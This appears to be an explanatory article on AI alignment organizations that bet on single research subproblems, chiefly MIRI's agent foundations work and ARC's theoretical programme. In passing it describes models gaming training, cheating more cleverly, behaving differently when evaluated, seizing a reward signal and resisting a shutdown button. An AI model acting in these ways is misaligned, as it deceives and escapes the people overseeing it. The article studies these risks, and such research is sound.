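# AI alignment organizations that staked their research on one core subproblem, and how those bets fared

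## What it means to bet on one core subproblem

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including in situations those people never foresaw. This is hard mainly because developers train modern systems on examples instead of programming them line by line, so they can see good behaviour on the examples without knowing what the system will do elsewhere.

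Researchers disagree about how badly today's models fall short. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that modern systems are not aligned with human intent. Both worry about much more capable models that do not exist yet, and the usual position in the field is that alignment work has to be done before those models are built.

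Alignment includes many smaller problems, such as working out what people want, telling whether a model is honest, monitoring it in use, and keeping its behaviour steady when circumstances change. An organization can build a portfolio by spreading its researchers over several approaches that could succeed or fail separately. Some organizations have instead made a concentrated bet, putting most of their research into one core subproblem that they believe the rest of alignment depends on.

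The word "separately" matters in that definition. Christiano describes the many current attempts to influence how models apply their training to new situations as a promising but very correlated set of bets. If capable models end up gaming their training however developers set up the details, all of those attempts fail together, so a laboratory with ten such projects is less diversified than it may appear.

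### What has to be true for the bet to pay off

Every concentrated bet rests on three premises:

- Solving the subproblem would make the rest of alignment tractable.
- Researchers can solve it before the systems it is meant for arrive.
- This organization's effort changes the odds of a good outcome.

Suppose a family's car won't start a week before a wedding 300 miles away. They decide that the starter motor is the only fault, and spend the week and all their repair money looking for a replacement. They may fit it and find that the gearbox has failed too, so the engine runs but the car still doesn't move. Or the starter may be the only fault, but the part arrives the day after the wedding. Or they may fit it in time, drive there, and learn that a cousin had been planning to collect them anyway, so the repair made no difference to whether they got there.

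The bet depends on all of these premises being true, so it can be unlikely to succeed even if each premise is fairly likely. The premises also require different kinds of evidence. A theorem may show that a subproblem is tractable, but it can't show that the rest of alignment depends on it or that there is enough time to finish.

### How neural networks learn, and what training leaves open

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero). The weights stay fixed after training, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A language model takes text in numerical form and outputs a probability for each possible next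 fragment of text. The largest models have trillions of weights.

Training sets those weights automatically, typically starting from random values and improving them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over many examples. Each step changes a weight *w* to *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step.

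A network with one weight can show how gradient descent works. The network outputs *w* times its input, and its only training example pairs an input of 2 with a target of 6. Starting from *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. Further steps move *w* toward 3, where the error is zero.

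The training distribution is the range of inputs from which training draws its examples, together with how often each kind appears. Here it contains a single case, which fits "multiply by three" as well as it fits "add four". A larger network could represent either rule, and its loss would be zero with both, but for an input of 10 the rules give 30 and 14. In this toy example, one more training case would show which rule is right. Real models can represent far more rules, and nobody can safely train them in the situations that worry alignment researchers most, such as one in which a model really could escape human control.

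The same gap exists for honesty. A model that always reports truthfully and one that does so only when somebody might check will score the same on every example that somebody checks. Gradient descent uses only those scores, so it can't favor the first model over the second. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. How often this happens is unclear, but it means developers can't infer from a clean training record that a model is honest. More testing would only partly help if, as Christiano claims, models can already tell when they are being evaluated.

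So far, analysing a model's weights mostly can't replace testing it. Christiano gives the example of a set of mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution. Anyone can run a leading model on them and count its correct answers, but nobody can predict the count by analysing how the model works. Most of the bets described next are attempts to make this kind of analysis work.

### The four organizations and what they chose

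Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account it turned to alignment around 2003, and from 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about.

Christiano founded ARC in 2021. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation's notice of his appointment to its board. ARC first chose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, and later moved to explaining neural networks mathematically. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical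 and abstract.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also started in 2021. Chris Olah, one of its founders, has led interpretability research there since the early days. His team's subproblem is mechanistic interpretability, explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, with its Google Brain group. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, worked on the same subproblem as Anthropic's team and later pulled back from the most ambitious version of it.

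Organizations concentrated on one subproblem because of small staffs as well as conviction. In a fundraising update, MIRI (2017) recalled that as early as 2015 it had discussed running several research programmes at once, but only for when it could support a larger team. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that it expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it grows more pessimistic about solving them or becomes large enough to branch out. An organization with only a few researchers may have to choose between one serious effort and several token ones, so a small nonprofit's focus on one problem is weaker evidence of its confidence than it looks.

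### The premises in ARC's own case

Christiano has been unusually explicit about what ARC's bet assumes, which makes it a good place to see the premises under pressure.

He is convinced that success would be transformative for alignment, though he acknowledges that this isn't obvious. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* questioned it, arguing that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their purposes and their circumstances, so even a complete account of the model's computation would not identify which parts of it matter. This is a difficulty for any bet on understanding networks from the inside. It probably doesn't defeat ARC's bet, because a method that predicts when a model will start deceiving people would be valuable under almost any account of what those people want. But it suggests that much of "the rest" would still need solving afterwards.

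ARC's bet looks worse on timing. Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he doubts that he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slows AI down. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is even more sceptical of ARC's theoretical approach, arguing that basically all progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) has come from experiment and intuition. Engineers built these systems without much theory, which is a fair reason to expect a theory to come late but does not show that no theory can explain them.

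Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases, those methods could work in principle, and the danger is that developers apply them badly. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since a capable researcher could instead help apply the existing methods better.

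AI systems might also do the research themselves. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and describes the hope that AIs will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating. Christiano expects such help to matter, but he expects it to arrive during a few chaotic months or years when human attention is scarce and AIs may still be poor at open-ended conceptual work. He therefore thinks preparing now is still valuable.

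All of these percentages are one person's guesses, and the post that contains most of them was also meant to recruit staff. They are useful because they show where the head of the organization thinks his own bet is weakest, which is not where an outsider might look first. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below one half.

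### How to tell whether a bet paid off

Four questions are enough to judge how a bet fared.

- What did the researchers prove or build?
- Did they reach the main goal, the result that would have made the bet pay off as its authors intended?
- What made the organization continue or change course?
- What did the bet leave behind?

A group can prove many results without getting closer to its main goal if those results concern idealized cases that never connect with real systems. It can also miss its main goal but leave byproducts, which are results, tools, concepts or organizations that are useful whether or not the goal is ever reached. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) already shows some of this. Its report on the problem covered many possible solutions, most of which ARC no longer pursues, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The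 report's statement of the problem still explains the purpose of ARC's later research.

The reason an organization changed course needs the most careful interpretation. It may have learned that the subproblem is intractable, or it may have run out of money, lost people, or come to believe that AI was advancing too fast for the answer to matter. Those last three reasons are little evidence about the subproblem itself. It helps when an organization says in advance what would make it give up. Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to abandon a method for explaining neural networks if the method does not scale as well as the training process itself.

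Organizations also differ in how much they staked. At MIRI and ARC, the bet took up most of the organization's research, so a loss put the organization's purpose in question. MIRI's expenses ran between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the low point in 2022 after it had scaled back, according to MIRI (2025), and its two main teams now do communications and governance. An interpretability team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind can concentrate on one subproblem while the company funds other alignment work, and if the bet goes badly, the team's researchers can move to another project at the company. Testing their methods on the company's own models lets them find out sooner when a method doesn't work, but also puts more pressure on them to show quickly that it is useful.

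## MIRI's theory of idealized agents

MIRI had no large models of its own to experiment on, and from about 2013 its researchers argued that the first obstacle was conceptual anyway. They believed that even with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, nobody could write a program that would reliably pursue the goals its programmers intended. If they were right, faster chips and cleverer engineering couldn't solve the problem, because nobody could say what the engineering was supposed to approximate.

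*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, compared the study of general intelligence to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing automaton couldn't be a mere machine, because no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an idealized program could lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree, then work backwards from the finished games to the best next move. The full tree is far too big to build, but the ideal gave programmers a standard for judging their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar standard for general intelligence.

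MIRI's researchers thought developers would need to understand exactly which problem a system should solve and why that particular system would solve it. Work on the first question could start at once, but the second had to wait until somebody had a practical design for smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's researchers did not think testing alone was enough. In one of their examples, a 2002 evolutionary search meant to produce an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution, and a much smarter system could surprise its developers in worse ways.

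Soares and Fallenstein also chose problems they thought nobody could safely hand over to AI. A capable AI could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, but an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a bad choice for working out how to prevent such deception. They conceded that application came before theory in many fields, and claimed only that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

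MIRI later renamed the agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, according to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014, updated 2016).

### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The best existing theory of an ideal agent was AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes in its actions and returns observations and rewards. It starts with every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It discards the programs that don't match its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs.

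Nobody can run AIXI, but MIRI's objections to it would apply even if someone could. AIXI maximizes a reward signal, so it would do better by seizing the button that delivers the rewards than by doing what the person behind the button wants. Unlimited computing power would only make it better at this. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable.

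Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey by two MIRI researchers, explain the missing place with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so she can alter herself, and her own parts can go wrong. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but any real AI is in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant split the missing theory of Emmy into four subproblems:

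- **Decision theory:** how she can compare her possible actions when she will only ever take one of them.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can reason well about a world too big to fit in her head.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can build, or turn into, something smarter that keeps her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

Researchers in this area had often asserted AIXI's failures without analyzing them rigorously. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aimed to state these failures formally and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

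### Self-trust and the Löbian obstacle

An agent that can improve itself has to decide whether to trust the improved version. *Tiling agents*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The agent can't check in advance everything its successor will do. If it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. So it needs a general argument, roughly "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound".

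Suppose an AI runs a dam and opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that opening it is safe. The AI is considering a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor opens a gate only if it has found a proof that opening the gate is safe.
2. So if the successor opens gate 7, the axioms prove that opening gate 7 is safe.
3. If the axioms prove that opening gate 7 is safe, then it is safe.
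4. The same goes for every other gate, so the successor is safe.

Step 3 looks harmless, but the AI can't justify it. Write *P* for "opening gate 7 is safe" and □*P* for "the axioms prove *P*". Step 3 is then □*P* → *P*. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the axioms prove □*P* → *P*, they also prove *P* itself:

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

So the AI can take step 3 for gate 7 only if its axioms already prove that gate 7 is safe. To approve the successor in general, it needs step 3 for every gate, including the dangerous ones. For those, Löb's theorem would turn step 3 into a false proof that they are safe. The AI could avoid this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, by proving the safe gates safe one at a time, but then it would be doing the successor's work.

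If *P* is a contradiction, □*P* → *P* means that the axioms are consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Kurt Gödel's famous result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

A parent agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms that its own axioms can prove sound, but the axioms then get weaker with each generation. Trusting the successor without any proof leads to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that assumes its future self will do a job can put it off forever.

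Demski and Garrabrant report that the positive results cover only restricted kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a threshold. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong offered no positive result. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic ones for agents that maximize expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability). MIRI had moved much of its effort elsewhere by then, but the 12-year gap is still a bad sign for theory that was supposed to be ready before the systems it describes.

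It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters for alignment. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about continuing the tiling research, thought it important for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but was more excited about research in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed. An engineering paper, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), takes a similar approach. Its agent can modify only a small adapter and the software around a frozen base model, and each change must pass a statistical test with a fixed error budget. Such tests can select only among behaviours the frozen model already produces, so the design mostly avoids the problem that worried MIRI.

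### Logical uncertainty

Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but they could find out by calculating, without observing anything new in the world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If *A* implies *B*, the theory requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

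*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the perfect reasoner with a market. For each mathematical statement, the market sells a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Each day's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, so 30 cents means 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing proved theorems. Traders decide what to buy and sell based on the prices and the date, using any strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

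A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. On each day, a trader's holdings have one value for each way of marking statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, so it can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

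Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit is a 7" for more and more distant digits. A trader can sell one share, wait until somebody computes the digit, and then sell another. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and gains about 20 cents for as long as the price stays at 30. If the price stayed at 4 cents, another trader would profit by buying. A logical inductor therefore can't keep either price, and it learns to give distant digits a probability of about 10%. This assumes that no efficient method predicts the digits. If one existed, a trader could use it, and prices would have to reflect the better predictions.

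The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of publishing theorems. The proof gives an algorithm that starts with a list of every efficient trader. The algorithm gives each trader a budget to limit its losses and combines them into a single trader that includes more of the list each day. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit.

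Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. Consider the statement "this statement is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents everyone should buy it, and at 50 cents everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues required traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so at some price in between they neither buy nor sell.

"Logical Induction" then shows that many desirable properties follow from the one criterion. A logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to assign them high probability, often long before anyone could prove them. It also has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and it trusts its future beliefs over its present ones. The last property is some progress on self-trust, though it concerns beliefs rather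 than a successor's actions.

Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and it does not decide what is worth thinking about. Its good properties hold only eventually, and the researchers proved that every logical inductor has this limitation. No computable formula can give a date by which a provable statement will reach, say, 99% probability, because such a formula would let a computer decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible. A shorter presentation of the result, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), offers it as a partial solution.

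MIRI was already hedging its bet when this result came out. *New paper* (2016), a MIRI announcement from July of that year, promised news of a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty within weeks and said that about half of MIRI's research time would now go to its new machine learning agenda.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor offers somebody two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and a closed one. The person may take both boxes or only the closed one. If the predictor predicted that the person would take only the closed box, it has already put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left the box empty.

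Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time:

- People who take only the closed box get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- People who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

The predictor doesn't even have to be good. Taking only the closed box comes out ahead whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, still recommends taking both boxes. It compares actions by what they cause, and nothing the person does now can change what is in the closed box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both yields an extra $1,000. The theory's defenders say that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

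In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is accurate because it has worked out, at least approximately, what that function returns. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) therefore doesn't hold the prediction fixed while varying its choice. If the function returns "closed box only", the predictor will have foreseen that and filled the box.

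Evidential decision theory, a rival approach, also recommends taking only the closed box, because it treats the choice as evidence about what is inside. This reasoning fails in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, but giving it up doesn't lower the risk of cancer. An FDT agent smokes, because its decision has no influence on the lesion.

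In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver predicts that the passenger will pay after reaching town. Causal and evidential agents would refuse to pay once they were in town, so the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the lift.

Puzzles like these are more realistic for software than for people, since anyone can copy a program or read its code. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda describes a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that reasons causally will defect, even though its copy is bound to make the same move. The agenda also cites a 2014 result in which programs read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove certain facts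 about their opponent, yet still can't be exploited.

To be a complete theory, FDT needs an account of what it means to suppose that a fixed function returns something it does not return, and nobody has a general one. When an agent supposes that its own output is different, it seems right to change the output of an exact copy too. But Soares and Fallenstein ask what to do about a program in another language that computes the same thing, or one that agrees with the agent only 98% of the time.

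Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple attempt that can fail badly. An agent that knows its own code can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "taking the $5 yields *x* and taking the $10 yields *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10.

This agent ends up with $5 if it searches for long enough. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Humans have no trouble with this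 choice, which suggested to Demski and Garrabrant that people do something that the formal theories leave out.

### Worlds too large to model

An agent can sometimes do better by deciding what to do before it learns the facts. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% each time and she always loses 25 cents.

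Updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, recommends following the plan that would have looked best before the draw, so Alice keeps her card hidden. This works if she could have foreseen every situation. An agent much smaller than its world can't do that, and the true world may not be among the possibilities it considers. In that case, many of the usual guarantees for probabilistic reasoning fail, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

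MIRI later tried to build new frameworks to address these difficulties. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed, lets an agent reason with sets of probability distributions and prepare for the worst case within them, so the agent doesn't need one hypothesis that describes the world exactly. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames model the boundary between agent and world. A frame is a table with the agent's options along one side, the environment's options along the other, and the resulting world in each cell. The same physical situation can have many frames, depending on where one draws the boundary, whereas AIXI assumes a single boundary. MIRI (2020) considered these two frameworks its most interesting public work of that year.

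### Whether results about ideal agents apply to trained networks

The main objection to this research is that modern AI systems aren't built from axioms, markets or decision theories. Gradient descent sets a network's weights, and no developer chooses how the network will reason about decision problems, so a theorem about a perfect reasoner may not apply to the systems that training produces. An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the 2014 document, raised a related objection. The commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful safety theory before advanced AI existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

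Demski and Garrabrant reply that they wanted to remove confusion about agency, and never expected future AIs to be written in formal logic or to fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals". Existing concepts of agency fail when the agent is part of its world, and they think developers who rely on those concepts while building powerful systems will be in a bad position. They compare their research to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

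The comparison with Shannon's chess tree is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will ever run a logical inductor, since nobody ever ran Shannon's full tree either. It is weaker on timing, because networks became capable while the basic concepts were still confused, and needing clearer concepts doesn't mean they will arrive soon enough. It also makes the bet hard to judge, because a result that doesn't have to connect to any particular failure in a real system can't be faulted for lacking that connection.

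Subsystem alignment is the part that comes closest to trained networks. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful enough search for good solutions may find one that is itself a search with its own goal. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. Gradient descent is also a search, so the worry applies to it directly. Other researchers later used the idea extensively.

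They also give a formal reason to distrust testing. Suppose a program should only ever print 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. A tester who can't understand the code can only watch the output. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest wait for that 0 grows faster than any computable function of the length. So no testing period computed from the program's length is long enough for certainty. But this result covers arbitrary programs, and the networks that gradient descent finds may be much easier to judge.

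### What MIRI solved and what it left open

The work on logical uncertainty is the clearest success. Researchers already had lists of properties that a good reasoner should have. In 2016 they found a single criterion that implied most of these properties and an algorithm that met it, although nobody had a practical version of the algorithm.

MIRI researchers and their collaborators also found a very general solution to the "grain of truth" problem, the question of how agents can learn about one another when each is part of the other's world. If each simulates the other, the simulation never ends. Their solution still requires agents with unlimited computing power. It gives every agent access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the device, and answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox.

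Self-trust has only partial solutions, and decision theory still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, which FDT needs to reason about what would happen if a function returned a different output. Other parts of the 2014 agenda also remained open. Soares and Fallenstein imagined scoring an AI by how much diamond exists after it has acted. A programmer can define diamond by its atomic structure, but the AI's model of the world might be a program in which nothing corresponds to an atom, and nobody knew how to find the diamonds in such a model.

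No one had a fully satisfactory set of preferences for an AI with a shutdown button. Such an AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. Soares and Fallenstein credited Armstrong with a partial solution, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the broader problem as open in 2019.

MIRI's main goal was to understand agency well enough to make the alignment problem manageable, and these results fell well short of that. It had already moved much of its effort to a confidential research program in 2017, while a smaller amount of work on agent foundations continued in public.

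## MIRI's confidential program and its turn to policy

The year before MIRI began its confidential program, a possible funder looked very closely at its public research and came away mostly unconvinced.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that counts AI risk among its main causes, found MIRI's work so hard to assess that it organized a review of five recent results. MIRI picked results it considered noteworthy, favoring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

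Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers in detail. The advisers were Christiano, who later founded ARC, Olah and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and whether it mattered for AI safety. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential.

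Overall, the reviewers considered the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

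MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was going well, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This may be right, since few people had the background to judge the work. But if experts are likely to be unimpressed either way, a funder needs some other sign of progress, and Open Philanthropy didn't see a compelling one.

MIRI and the advisers also disagreed at a deeper level, because the advisers were asking what would make deep learning safer, while MIRI doubted that anyone should build smarter-than-human AI that way. In its response, MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed more theoretically principled paradigms than present-day machine learning. If that's correct, the fact that agent foundations won't help with deep learning is a weak criticism, because nothing else will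 help enough either.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It chose to make a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, few others were working on these risks, and MIRI had written about aligning an AI's values long before most people. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about the work. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received (MIRI 2016).

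A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, and nobody of comparable standing had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's research before. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

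On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. That is enough to justify a grant from a funder willing to back long shots, though it doesn't mean the research was likely to work. One excellent theorem couldn't resolve the doubts about deep learning.

### An alternative to gradient descent

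By then MIRI was already changing direction. MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year, in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the new work only in outline. Its main themes were:

- **New foundations for optimization.** MIRI wanted a general method for finding systems that do well at a task, as gradient descent does, but one designed from the start to produce systems that people could understand and align.
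- **Transparent cognition.** It wanted to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI.
- **Experiments on alignment problems.** It wanted to test deeper problems in software than anyone had tested there before.

MIRI did not require its replacement for gradient descent to be as fast, cheap or easy to use as existing machine learning. Soares warned that the new methods would not be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

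The researchers wanted software that would let them test their intuitions quickly, and they wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. Writing software also made it easier for MIRI to grow, because it could now use excellent engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

Soares called the aim of both programs "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task.

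The confidential program grew out of agent foundations, and Soares thought that people who found logical induction dull would probably find the new work dull too. But it was a separate program with a more practical target, and the failure MIRI later announced was of this program, not agent foundations.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares's most distinctive reason was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI.

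Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so publishing it can't speed up AI. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought the consequences of MIRI's ideas might take years to become clear.

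This worry also affected the research. MIRI's researchers reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. They thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders would benefit. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

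These reasons aren't all strongest under the same assumption about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Soares acknowledged that the danger of helping AI developers matters less if deep learning is already close to that point, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone. Saving time on explanations, however, matters most in that case. MIRI was unsure about the date and disagreed about it internally, so it could reasonably give both reasons.

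Soares also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, help other researchers, get scientific feedback and attract money, and keeping secrets would itself be a burden.

MIRI's funding held up better than he had feared. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. MIRI could now raise more than it had in 2016 while showing outsiders much less, so the loss of scrutiny put no immediate pressure on its budget.

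The loss of feedback was probably more serious. Soares admitted that the case that the research was making progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Outside criticism is especially valuable in that situation, because researchers have few other ways to discover that they are fooling themselves. Yet in 2019 a professor couldn't read and dispute the work of MIRI's largest research program, as one could with a MIRI paper in 2016.

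Even a claimed success was hard to check. Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working mostly on the new research. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected this to "eventually", explaining that he no longer put much time into writing papers.

### "Largely failed"

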